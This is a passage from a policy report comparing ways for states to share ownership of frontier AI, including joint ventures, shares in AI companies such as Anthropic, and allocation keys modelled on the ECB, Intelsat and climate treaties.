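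Leicht argues that governments would have to fund the venture because capital markets outside the United States are too shallow. He would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and leave room for Britain, Japan and South Korea, whose ties to Washington make them unreliable partners for now. Countries that join later could pay more to enter. No single country in this group would dominate, but the European Union would easily hold a majority if ownership were proportional to economic size and its members voted as a bloc. Canada and Australia would then have replaced one dominant partner with another, though perhaps a friendlier one. A charter could prevent this by capping the votes of any bloc.

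Leicht worries most about defection. The United States could offer one member large data centres and relief from export controls in return for leaving, and he doubts that Britain, for example, would refuse. He proposes that members commit most of the money, talent and access to infrastructure in advance, so that the project might survive a departure. But this requirement would make governments more hesitant to join, especially those with the best alternatives, whose contributions the venture most needs.

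A reply by guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. Leicht partly invites this by saying that some readers will take the plan as proof that the project is impossible. Even if the plan costs $500 billion, a smaller venture could still be worthwhile, but it would need a purpose other than matching the leaders.

### Would an access contract be worth more?

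The main objection to all these ventures is that a share in a second-rate model may be worth less than a contract for a first-rate one. Leicht partly agrees. He would prefer that middle powers secure access agreements and make American developers depend on them in return, with a frontier project as the fallback. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he says that American laboratories want partnerships with established industries for their money, data and place in supply chains. A country with strong manufacturers could use that to bargain for access without buying a share in a joint venture, though it would lose this advantage if the United States rebuilt the same industries at home.

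Leicht notes that in 2026 xAI, an American developer close to the frontier, was renting computing capacity to its competitor Anthropic. He infers that such companies see no business case for being second-best. He adds that Europe lacks both a frontier laboratory and the computing capacity to train a frontier model. A joint venture would start well behind companies that were themselves struggling to keep up.

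The comparison changes if the supplier of the leading model might withdraw it. In an invented example, the leading model is worth $100 billion a year to a country, and the joint venture's weaker model is worth $70 billion. A contract for the leading model costs $10 billion a year, and a share in the venture costs $15 billion. Suddenly losing access with no substitute causes $60 billion a year in disruption. A country that already has the venture's model avoids that disruption and still has a model worth $70 billion a year.

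| Chance of losing access | Contract alone | Share alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82 | 55 | 73.5 |
| 20% | 58 | 55 | 69 |
| 40% | 26 | 55 | 63 |

The contract does better than the share in the first two rows, as the objection predicts. But a country may hold both, and the share then works as insurance. On these figures, the share is worth adding once the chance of losing access passes about 12%. That threshold rises only to 15% if the venture's model is worth 40 instead of 70, but to 35% if the share costs three times as much. The venture's cost matters more here than how far its model lags the frontier, so Leicht's cost figure is the strongest evidence against a share.

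Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a cut-off is, and the June episode is only one case. European leaders nevertheless take the danger seriously. At the December summit Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. A contract could provide for compensation after a withdrawal, but a company cannot guarantee that its government will let it deliver.

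Open models are a stronger alternative to the share than the contract is. Suppose a country keeps a free model worth 60 in reserve, at a cost of 2. With a 20% chance of losing access, the contract and the free model together are worth 80, against 69 for the contract and the share. The *Blueprint* estimates that open models lag by about three months for some capabilities and by more than six months overall. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences restrict what states may do with such models (Meta's Llama, for example, excludes most military uses) and that governments may stop companies from releasing stronger ones. These are good reasons to doubt that the supply will last, but weaker reasons to pay for a share today, because a state can keep running weights it has already downloaded, and their value will fall only as newer models surpass them.

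Abecassis and colleagues also argue that a partnership could be useful without leading the field, because it would train engineers, produce good datasets and strengthen its members' position in negotiations. A country with a tolerable alternative can ask an American supplier for better terms, and this may be the best reason to own part of a model that it hopes never to rely on. Yet the *Blueprint* concedes that only a model competitive with the frontier would reduce its members' exposure to dependency and weakness. This standard seems too strict, because a model a year behind could keep hospitals and tax offices running after a supplier cut off access, even if it could not match the leading model in research or war.

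But such insurance works only if the model exists before the supplier withdraws. Leicht's project would take about four years, so a coalition that waited for its access agreements to fail would pay the higher price and still spend those years without a frontier model. A government that sees a serious risk of losing access would have to start paying while its contract was still in force, when voters would find the expense hardest to understand.

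## The case for letting states buy shares in an AI company

A government that cannot justify that expense to its voters could instead buy part of a company that already builds frontier models. Bostrom proposes this under the name "open global investment". One or more companies would build AGI under the laws of their host state. People, funds and governments everywhere could buy shares, including governments the host state regards as rivals. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. He says the plan is close to how the industry already works and that he isn't strongly committed to it. He wants people to compare it with a national project or a treaty body, and he thinks the comparison gives a reason to resist nationalisation.

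### The ceiling and the high-vote shares

Bostrom would let a single foreign country own perhaps up to 20% of the company, apparently counting its government and citizens together. If every share had one vote, two countries with 20% each could together block any decision that needed two thirds of the votes.

But a ceiling on shares does little to limit votes in Bostrom's sketch, because a share carries from 1 to 1,000 votes depending on which of the three classes it belongs to. In the invented company described earlier, which issued 1,000 shares, a country that reaches the ceiling with 200 first-class shares gets 20% of the profit but only 1.7% of the votes, while a country with a single third-class share gets 0.1% of the profit and 8.5% of the votes. A charter would need a separate limit on votes, which the sketch lacks.

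This imbalance also makes the high-vote shares a cheap reward for states that accept AI rules. If a company worth $1.5 trillion charged the same price for every class, a state could buy that 8.5% of the votes for $1.5 billion. The other owners would lose influence but no profit. In a note, Bostrom suggests that the United States could offer the right to buy these shares to persuade countries to restrict chip exports to its rivals or adopt other measures for responsible AI. Rewarding export restrictions fits badly with his invitation to rivals, because the Chinese government would have little reason to trust a company that sold its high-vote shares to countries that kept chips from China.

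### Why a company?

Bostrom prefers a company partly because property law already exists. Investors, courts and governments know how it works, while a treaty body would need rules that nobody had tested. (How far American law would protect a foreign state's shares in a crisis is a separate question.)

Bostrom also expects that politicians and business leaders with money in the company would have a personal reason to oppose its seizure. He compares this to multinationals that bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with weak courts. Shares would also offer rival states an alternative to open hostility, although he concedes that this would not at present persuade them to give up their own programmes. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues also supports shared ownership. If two fully hostile rivals each owned 20% of the other's success, the chance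 of disaster in the no-information case would fall from 75% to about 67%.

The plan's greatest practical advantage is that it could start at once, without a treaty and with little public money. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026 is good evidence for this. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the offering and a related private sale raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The amount raised is over a fifth of the $500 billion that Leicht thinks a coalition of middle powers would have to find over four years.

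### What state funds own and how they can vote

State funds were buying into AI developers well before Anthropic's listing. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, from December 2025, lists MGX, an investment firm backed by the United Arab Emirates, among OpenAI's investors. In early 2026, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* lists MGX and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, among the other investors. Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO* adds the Qatar Investment Authority. In May, GIC (2026) announced that it had co-led another round, in which MGX and Temasek also invested.

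These are large sums but small fractions of the company. Financial Express reports that GIC has built a stake worth billions of dollars. At the valuation on listing, each $5 billion would be a third of 1% of the company.

Anthropic has five classes of share, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | public investors | one a share, 49.9% in total |
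| F (a single share) | a company run by the seven founders | 50.1% |
| T (a single share) | the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five independent trustees | elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | mainly business partners | none, with some legal exceptions |
| E | employees other than the founders | limited matters only |

No class is reserved for states. A state that reached Bostrom's ceiling by buying 20% of the Class A shares would cast just under 10% of the votes on general matters, and the founders could still outvote a state that bought all of them every time. Such a state would also have no say in who fills most of the board's seats. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as leaving the founders largely in charge indefinitely, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

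The founders can lose their majority. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F share is redeemed for nothing. After that, Class A holders would have far more weight on general matters, but Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic.

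Anthropic has thus separated profit from votes, much as Bostrom suggests, but has given the extra votes to its founders rather than to countries that accept AI rules. Other companies may offer states even less. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which went public in June, concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027. Until then, a government that wants OpenAI shares has to negotiate for them privately.

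### Is open ownership more equal?

Bostrom argues that a company open to all investors would spread gains and influence more evenly than a project owned by the United States. He compares the two using Gini coefficients, which range from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, where one person has everything.

To find the coefficient, line up the world's people from the poorest to the richest in whatever is being shared, and plot what fraction of the total the first 10% own, the first 20% and so on. The result is called the Lorenz curve. If *B* is the area under it, the coefficient is

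*G* = 1 − 2*B*

Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned the whole project in equal shares, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base 0.042 and height 1, so *B* = 0.021 and *G* = 0.958.

For the open company, Bostrom uses an estimate of how unequally people own the world's stocks. Global wealth has a Gini coefficient of about 0.89, and stocks are more concentrated than wealth overall. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, own 54% of the country's public equities but about 35% of its wealth. He therefore guesses that the coefficient for stocks is 0.90 to 0.92.

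The gap is more significant than it looks. When a fraction *f* of humanity owns everything in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 − *f*. Moving from 0.96 to between 0.90 and 0.92 is therefore like widening equal ownership from 4% of the world's people to between 8% and 10%. As Bostrom points out, the comparison also favours the national project by assuming that all Americans would share equally. He adds that taxes on shareholders' profits would spread the gains of an open company further.

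Even so, the comparison assumes that ownership of an AI company's shares follows the same pattern as ownership of all other stocks. Financial Express reports that Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after the listing, while each founder would keep shares worth around $18 billion. The comparison also leaves out what investors pay for their shares. Someone who buys at a fair price earns an ordinary return if the company does no better than expected.

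The figures are even less informative about influence. Suppose people owned Anthropic's Class A shares in the pattern that Bostrom estimates for stocks. Those shares carry 49.9% of the votes and seven people control the rest, so the coefficient for votes would be 1 − 0.499 × (1 − *G*), or between 0.95 and 0.96. By this measure, influence over general shareholder matters would be about as unequal as in the American national project.

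The comparison also omits a joint venture of several states. The nine founding members in Forethought's plan have roughly 9% of the world's population. If their citizens owned the venture equally, the coefficient would be about 0.91, in the middle of Bostrom's range for stocks. Forethought would not divide ownership equally, but the calculation shows that Bostrom's argument is much stronger against nationalisation than against joint ownership.

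### States that cannot pay

Poor states would own very little of the company. At Anthropic's listing price, 1% cost about $15 billion. By Singh's valuations, 1% would have cost $4.6 million in 2021 and $3.8 billion early in 2026, so delay has been expensive. Latecomers also had to compete for shares. Investors wanted almost seven times as many as were on sale, and Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that bankers had told them existing backers would come first.

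Bostrom answers that people in poor countries would probably have even less influence over a national project or a privately held company. He adds that charities, religious organisations or a fund under the United Nations could buy shares on their behalf. In a later edition of the paper, he also cites proposals for governments to borrow money to invest in AI. Borrowing makes the investment riskier, though, and a poor country could still be repaying the loan after the shares collapsed. Forethought's plan is more generous, because the shares it sets aside for states in good standing are free.

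### Owners who want profit

In the discussion below that edition, one reader argued that the profit motive can corrupt a company, as it did in tobacco and fossil fuels. Bostrom replied that officials and the heads of charities also abuse their positions, and that governments could still prohibit harmful products. He sees an advantage in that both the company and the host government would have to favour a dangerous step, whereas a national project needs only the government's approval.

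This is a reasonable defence for the American public. But a foreign state holds neither veto unless it and its allies have enough votes to control the company. The state's own fund may also press for faster growth, since such funds usually exist to earn a return.

Anthropic's founders have protected the company from that pressure by keeping most of the votes. They warn in the prospectus, The Straits Times reports, that this could lead to decisions against shareholders' financial interests. But the arrangement weakens every outside shareholder, including a government that would have voted for more caution. A company can hardly give foreign states real influence while fully insulating itself from its shareholders.

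Another reader objected that the plan would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom favours a presumption against retroactively confiscating what people earned under existing rules. He would allow higher taxes on the largest fortunes, for example an extra 10% on income above $1 trillion. However, most of the revenue from taxing the company itself would go to the United States, and Bostrom accepts that this gives other governments a reason to prefer a venture like Intelsat.

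### Paying for restraint

Buying shares on the open market compensates nobody for restraint, which is the plan's most serious weakness for the bargain this report examines. A state that stops training frontier models pays the same price for shares as one that carries on. The funds from Singapore, Qatar and the Emirates invested on commercial terms alongside private firms. Bostrom offers the plan as a way to soften rivalry and doesn't claim that it pays for restraint. He allows that China might be more willing to close its programme for a joint intergovernmental project than for an American company, even one in which it could invest on equal terms.

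An ordinary share purchase would give a capable state much less than it wants. In the first worked example, the mid-sized power turned down a free 2% share that came without access to the models. It would have needed a free 2.5% share, or a smaller share with a contract for access.

High-vote shares could make up part of the difference if the state cared about influence. But a state might buy them and then restart its programme. Taking the shares away would damage the property rights on which the plan rests, unless the charter had made the extra votes conditional from the start. Such conditions are feasible, since the founders' share in Anthropic already lapses under set conditions, and Class N shares generally convert to Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires them. A charter could likewise convert a state's high-vote shares into ordinary ones if inspectors found that the state had broken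 the agreement.

Someone would still have to pay for any free or discounted shares. The directors of a listed company would find it hard to justify giving stock to foreign governments, but the United States or a group of allies could buy shares on the market and grant them to states that stopped. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 2.5% stake for one state would cost $37.5 billion. Governments that spent that much would want a rule for deciding how much each state's restraint was worth.

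## Dividing the shares by GDP, population, contribution or forgone capability

Restraint is only one thing an allocation key could measure. Negotiators could also count states, people, GDP or payments, or combine several of these. If they give each quantity a weight *w*, and the weights add up to one, the share of member *i* is

*sᵢ* = *w*₁(*xᵢ*₁/*X*₁) + *w*₂(*xᵢ*₂/*X*₂) + …

Here *xᵢ*₁ is how much of the first quantity member *i* has, and *X*₁ is the total for all members. If the first quantity is population, *xᵢ*₁/*X*₁ is the fraction of the members' combined population that lives in country *i*. For equal shares, every member counts as one.

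The formula does not determine which quantities deserve a weight. Aristotle noticed this difficulty in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he wrote that people agree a fair distribution follows merit but disagree about what counts as merit.

### Five countries under six keys

Suppose the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Nigeria and Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, were the only owners of a venture. The population and GDP figures below are rounded estimates for 2025–26, with GDP at market exchange rates. The payments are invented.

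The example uses the electrical power of data centres that specialise in AI as a proxy for capability. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, identified these among 9,946 data centres using public evidence such as power density and liquid cooling, then projected capacity in 2030 from published expansion plans. The example assumes that Nigeria and Tuvalu have none.

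| | Population | GDP | Payment | AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 350 million | $31 trillion | $60 billion | 35.3 GW |
| China | 1,410 million | $20 trillion | $25 billion | 2.5 GW |
| United Kingdom | 70 million | $4 trillion | $14 billion | 1.4 GW |
| Nigeria | 240 million | $0.3 trillion | $1 billion | 0 |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $70 million | 0 | 0 |

These figures produce the following shares, in per cent.

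| | Equal | Population | GDP | Half GDP, half population | Payment | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 16.9 | 56.1 | 36.5 | 60 | 90.1 |
| China | 20 | 68.1 | 36.2 | 52.1 | 25 | 6.4 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Nigeria | 20 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuvalu | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |

China's share is more than ten times as large under one key as under another. The half-and-half mix would even give it a majority, which no American government would accept. (If every country in the world belonged, the same mix would give China about 17% and the United States about 15%.)

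Even a small weight on capability changes the shares a lot. With 29% on capability and 71% on the half-and-half mix, the United States would own 52%, the same share as under MacAskill's plan. Negotiators who already know the result they want can choose weights that produce it, so a formula doesn't prove that they reasoned from principle.

### Counting states, people or GDP

The case for equal shares is based on sovereignty. Each state decides for itself whether to sign, and each has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, whatever its size. But equal shares in the example would give each Tuvaluan a stake 35,000 times as large as each American's. A people could also double its combined share by splitting one state into two. And if votes followed the shares, a rich member could cheaply buy the support of several tiny ones.

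A population key treats everyone alike, on the ground that AGI would affect everyone. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain made the same argument about the climate in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), where they proposed dividing the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases by population. The trouble is that governments would hold the shares. A citizen of a populous autocracy might never see the money, while her ruler cast votes in her name. Governments would hardly change birth rates for the sake of a dividend, but they might inflate a census. Nigeria last held one in 2006, and its states have long fought over the count because federal money partly depends on it. (MacAskill and Hadshar's worry about digital citizens applies to dividends as much as to votes.)

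GDP is harder to defend morally. In climate negotiations a high income is usually a reason to pay more, whereas here it would be a reason to receive more. The best argument for using GDP is that large economies have more to lose if AI disrupts them, and that powerful states will leave a venture if their share is far below their weight in the world. But a successful venture would make the richest members richer still, and if the shares were revised, their percentages would grow with their wealth. Governments want growth anyway, so dividing shares by GDP would distort their behaviour very little. They would still fight over how to measure it. China's economy is roughly a third smaller than America's at market exchange rates but roughly a third larger after adjusting for local prices, and the IMF's quota formula blends both measures.

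### Reward for contribution

Dividing shares by contribution gives the return to the states that risk their money. It also discourages free riding and makes it easier to raise capital, which matters if a training run costs a trillion dollars. But a state's ability to pay depends on its existing wealth. In the example, Nigeria contributes 0.33% of its annual GDP and the United States 0.19%, yet Nigeria's share is one sixtieth of the American share. Members who pay in kind would also have an incentive to overstate what their chips or engineers are worth.

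A payment is also a poor measure of what a member adds. Lloyd Shapley proposed a better one in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). Each member gets the average of what it adds by joining, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Suppose one state supplies all the money and another supplies the only machines that can make the chips. The venture is worth 100 with both states and nothing with only one. Whichever state joins second adds the full 100, and each is second in half the orders, so each should get 50, even if the money far exceeds the price of the machines.

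Now suppose a third state can supply the same machines. The financier adds 100 unless it arrives first, so its share rises to two thirds, and each supplier gets one sixth. The original supplier loses two thirds of its share even though it delivers the same thing as before.

Shapley's method thus rewards being hard to replace. The Netherlands would do very well out of it today and would have a strong incentive to stop anyone else from learning to make lithography machines. The method is also impractical for a treaty. Nine founding members could form 511 different groups, and the negotiators would have to agree on what each group could achieve alone. It is still useful as a check on a simpler key. If an essential supplier's share is far below its Shapley value, that supplier can credibly ask for more. (Intelsat took another approach and tied shares to each member's use of the satellites.)

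### The European Central Bank's mixed key

The half-and-half column in the example comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. The ECB belongs to the national central banks of the European Union. According to its *Capital subscription*, each national bank's share reflects its country's part of the Union's population and GDP, weighted equally. Germany has 21.8% and Malta 0.1%. The ECB updates the shares every five years and whenever a country joins or leaves. It uses data from the European Commission, so a government can't simply declare its own figures.

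The key sets how much a member may own, but the member has to pay for its share before it collects any profit. *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026) explains how this worked for Bulgaria. Before Bulgaria adopted the euro, its central bank had subscribed to 0.98% of the ECB's capital but had paid only 3.75% of that amount, just under €4 million, and received no profits. It paid the remaining €101.9 million on 1 January 2026. It can now collect its full share of the profits, and the ECB's Governing Council may ask it to help cover losses.

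This link between cost and benefit discourages exaggeration, because a country that overstated its GDP would also have to pay in more. But copying it in an AI venture would be hard on poor members, who would gain little from a generous population weight if they had to buy their shares at full price. With the half-and-half mix, Nigeria's 6.1% of a $1 trillion training run would cost $61 billion, a fifth of its annual GDP, while Britain's 5.3% would cost $53 billion, a little over 1% of its GDP.

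The ECB also does not use the key for most decisions. The Governing Council sets interest rates, and its governors take turns voting. Those from the five largest euro countries share four votes, and the other sixteen share eleven. Votes are weighted by paid-up capital only on shareholder matters, such as the division of profits, where Germany's weight is about 26%. An AI venture could likewise pay dividends by one key and decide on deployment by another. This would be a natural compromise between a populous state that wants income and a technologically advanced one that wants control.

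### Paying for forgone capability

None of the keys so far compensates a state for stopping its training of frontier models, because its population and GDP are the same whether or not it trains them. A key based on forgone capability would do so by giving the largest shares to the states with the most to give up, which are also the states whose restraint most benefits everyone else.

Under the rule set out earlier, a state gives up the value of going alone. Computing power is only a rough proxy for this value because it leaves out, for example, engineers and a supplier's lost exports. The key should also count only states that stop their own programmes. In a venture led by the United States, much of the American programme would continue under another name. Of the five countries in the example, only China and Britain would then have a claim, and they would divide the compensation 64 to 36.

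This key faces a serious moral objection. If racing to build AGI endangers everyone, a state that raced has imposed a risk on others, and by the principle that polluters should pay, it owes compensation rather than deserving it. Climate negotiators call this problem grandfathering, which means basing a country's allowance on its past emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did this by setting most industrial countries' targets as percentages of their 1990 emissions. Russia and Ukraine, whose industries had since collapsed, received large surpluses of allowances that they could sell without deliberately cutting emissions.

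A defender could reply that the shares are meant to improve safety, regardless of who deserves them. If giving shares to a reckless state is the only way to stop it, the rest of the world may be better off doing so. I think that reply holds for a single award that nobody expected, but it is much weaker once states see the award coming, because they can then race in order to qualify. The protocol's Clean Development Mechanism created a similar incentive. It issued credits to factories in developing countries for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making refrigerant. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destroying the gas that some plants produced extra HFC-23 in order to destroy it.

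### How large is a state's claim?

Nobody knows precisely how much computing power China has. Xie and colleagues project fourteen times as much capacity in the United States as in China. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from customs records and Chinese production that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. The *Blueprint*'s percentages, which came from an Epoch AI count of computing clusters in May 2025, imply five to one. With these ratios, China's share in the capability column would be 6%, 12% and 16% respectively.

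Part of the difference comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, by tracing how chips leave legitimate supply chains and by studying the market that resells them in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* made two independent estimates of the country's total, one from the supply of chips and one from the needs of its models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident in that number only to within an order of magnitude. A government negotiating over such a number would pick the end of the range that suited it.

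It can also be unclear whose capability a data centre represents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a cluster's location does not necessarily show who uses it, because many clusters can be used remotely. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 foreign data centres held about a fifth of China's computing power, and about a third of the computing power it could use to train the most advanced models. If a Chinese laboratory rents chips in Malaysia, China, Malaysia and the owner's home country could all claim them. Rivals could also affect the count. An American rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. Strict enforcement could reduce China's claim before anyone measured it.

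Counting planned capacity makes exaggeration even easier. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million H100-equivalents and China with 400,000. Almost all of the Emirati total seems to come from unbuilt campuses. Epoch AI lists two planned phases there, of about 20 million and 2.5 million, and says both figures are very rough guesses from the announced power supply. On TRG's numbers, the Emirates would receive 58 times as much as China, mostly for giving up capacity that is only planned. The example above also uses planned capacity, although Xie and colleagues adjust for how likely projects are to go ahead.

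Timing could matter even more than the choice of source. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, new computing capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5 times a year. A state whose capacity kept pace could multiply its claim by 2.5 if it waited a year before stopping. The first states to stop would receive the least, which is the opposite of what the venture needs. The members could prevent this by measuring every state's capability on a single date, before the negotiations began. But if the talks lasted several years, the figures would be badly out of date by the time anyone signed.

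### Limiting inflated claims

The best protection against false claims would be to compensate states only for chips they hand over or let inspectors seal, because a government that claimed two million chips would have to present them all. Compensation would also give governments a reason to reveal smuggled chips, which outsiders have been unable to count. To avoid repeating the HFC-23 mistake, the venture would have to offer less for each chip than its purchase price, so that nobody could profit by buying chips to surrender. This would work for hardware, but a state could still keep its engineers and training methods and rebuild later.

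Economists who study bankruptcy have looked at a similar problem, in which claims exceed the money available. One solution gives every claimant the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. Suppose a venture sets aside 5% of its equity for three states that claim 6%, 2% and 1%. The states would receive 2%, 2% and 1%. If the largest claimant exaggerated its claim to 12%, it would still get 2%. Under a proportional division, the same exaggeration would raise its award from 3.3% to 4%.

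A small claimant can still gain by exaggerating its claim, but it can never get more than an equal share. The rule disadvantages the state that gave up the most, which gets only a third of its claim. That state may well decide to keep its programme, so the venture risks losing the member it most needed to attract.

### States that never had the option

A capability key gives almost nothing to most of the world. The World Bank's *Compute* reports that in June 2025 high-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the 500 leading supercomputers. The figure probably understates China's capacity, but few people would dispute that Nigeria has very little. Nigerians would face the same danger from a reckless AI project as anyone else, but under this key they would receive no compensation because their country had been too poor to start one.

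Nigeria's promise may become more valuable later, as better algorithms and cheaper chips let more states build frontier models. A venture could allow for this by changing the weights over time. "Contraction and convergence", a proposal from the climate negotiations of the 1990s, would have gradually moved national emission allowances from existing emissions to equal amounts per person. A venture's compensation fund could likewise divide payments by capability alone at first and move to population over ten years. If the example's five countries shared such a fund, Nigeria's share would rise from nothing to 5.8% after five years and 11.6% after ten. Capable states would object to their declining shares, but they would receive their largest shares early, when their programmes were most valuable to them.

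### What Forethought's reserved 10% would pay

MacAskill's plan makes restraint a condition for receiving shares but not a factor in how they are divided. The plan reserves 10% of equity for countries in good standing and divides half of it equally among them and half in proportion to population. He does not make clear whether the venture's members would also receive part of this 10%. The table assumes that all 193 members of the United Nations qualify, that the world has 8.3 billion people, and that the venture pays out $100 billion in profit in one year.

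| | Equal half | Population half | Total | Dividend | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.026% | 0.145% | 0.17% | $170 million | $0.71 |
| Tuvalu | 0.026% | 0.000006% | 0.026% | $26 million | $2,590 |

If the nine founders took no part, Nigeria's total would be about 10% higher and Tuvalu's 5% higher. Either way, a Tuvaluan would receive more than 3,000 times as much as a Nigerian. Tuvalu's dividend would be over a third of its GDP, while Nigeria's would be less than a thousandth of Nigeria's GDP.

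This looks absurd as compensation, since Tuvalu could never have trained a frontier model, but it makes more sense as a way to win universal support. If the whole 10% were divided by population, Tuvalu would receive about $12,000 a year and have little reason to turn away an outlaw developer that wanted to build a data centre there. But the venture could surely buy Tuvalu's cooperation for less than $26 million, and a smaller equal portion would leave more for Nigeria.

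The plan is least attractive to capable states. China would get about 0.9% for closing one of the world's two leading AI programmes. India would get slightly more, because it has more people, and would give up far less. Even the mid-sized power in the first worked example needed 2.5% without access to the models. The plan would give China restricted access, which would reduce the equity it needed, but a government that rated its chances higher than the mid-sized power did would want considerably more.

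Dividing a fixed 10% among the states that qualify also gives each of them a reason to want others excluded. If China lost its good standing, Nigeria's share would rise from 0.17% to 0.20%. The venture could avoid this by holding China's portion in trust, which would leave China a growing sum to collect once it regained good standing.

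## How Intelsat and Euratom set shares and votes

The states that founded Intelsat in 1964 divided the satellite network by how much each country expected to use it, so they did not have to choose between population and GDP. Each member paid its percentage of the cost and cast the same percentage of the votes. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which six states founded in 1957, had separate treaty rules for money, votes, access and ownership rather than a single percentage for each member.

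### The first American share

The annex to Intelsat's founding agreement, published in HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the first American share as 61.0%. Forethought gives 60.1%, but the annex must be right, because the nineteen founders' quotas add up to 100% only with its figure.

| Founder | Quota | Payment towards the first $200 million |
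|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | $122 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | $16.8 million |
| France and West Germany | 6.1% each | $12.2 million each |
| Canada | 3.75% | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75% | $5.5 million |
| Italy | 2.2% | $4.4 million |
| Japan and Switzerland | 2.0% each | $4 million each |
| Ten others | 5.7% together | $11.4 million together |

The negotiators estimated future use from international telephone traffic. Forethought notes that they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

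COMSAT, a privately owned company, held the American share. According to its anniversary booklet (COMSAT, 1978), it was formed in February 1963 with a mandate from Congress to set up the network with other countries. Telephone carriers could buy half of its stock and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the whole system. When it sold its stock in 1964, it raised $200 million, as much as the members expected the network to cost, so the United States had little need for its partners' money.

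In these early years, the quotas changed mainly when new members joined, and also when a member declined to pay for an overrun. They did not follow actual use. Nobody had to contribute beyond the first $200 million, but members that did could take over part of the quotas of those that declined. A similar rule would suit an AI project whose training runs keep getting more expensive, though poorer members' shares would shrink with every new model.

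### The floor and the extra votes

Newcomers joined by reducing everyone else's quota in proportion, but their original quotas could not add up to more than 17%. The founders therefore kept at least 83% between them, and the American share could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or 50.6%. (Forethought gives 50.5%. Had the Americans started from 60.1%, the same sum would have left them with 49.9% and no majority.)

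Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone once the governing committee had a quorum. A quorum required the presence of other members holding at least 8.5% of the votes. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, user charges and the terms for new members, the members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. At the start this meant 73.5% of all votes. The rule did not name the United States but gave it a veto, because the other eighteen founders had only 39% between them.

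The requirement for 12.5 points beyond the American share also gave the Europeans a veto, if they voted together. They held 30.5% of the votes, while Canada, Australia and Japan held 8.5%. If all of Europe refused, the Americans and the other three had 69.5%, four points too few. But if the committee had not decided within 60 days, the requirement dropped from 12.5 points to 8.5 for the choice of satellites for the first global network, and for its budget, contracts and launches. The Americans then needed only the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, the three countries whose presence at the negotiations they had demanded as a counterweight to Europe. A united Europe could therefore delay the early technical choices, which mattered most to the Americans, by only two months.

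The European veto over everything else was also more fragile than it looked. Suppose newcomers from outside Europe held a fraction *x* of the quotas and sided with the Americans. The votes available to the United States besides its own would then be

8.5(1 − *x*) + 100*x* = 8.5 + 91.5*x*

This reaches 12.5 when *x* is about 4.4%, so the votes of a few friendly newcomers would have been enough to pass decisions without Europe. A threshold fixed at 73.5% of all votes would have preserved Europe's veto until the newcomers held 13%. Allies negotiating an AI charter should therefore check whether they will still have a veto after later members join, especially if the largest owner has a say in admitting those members.

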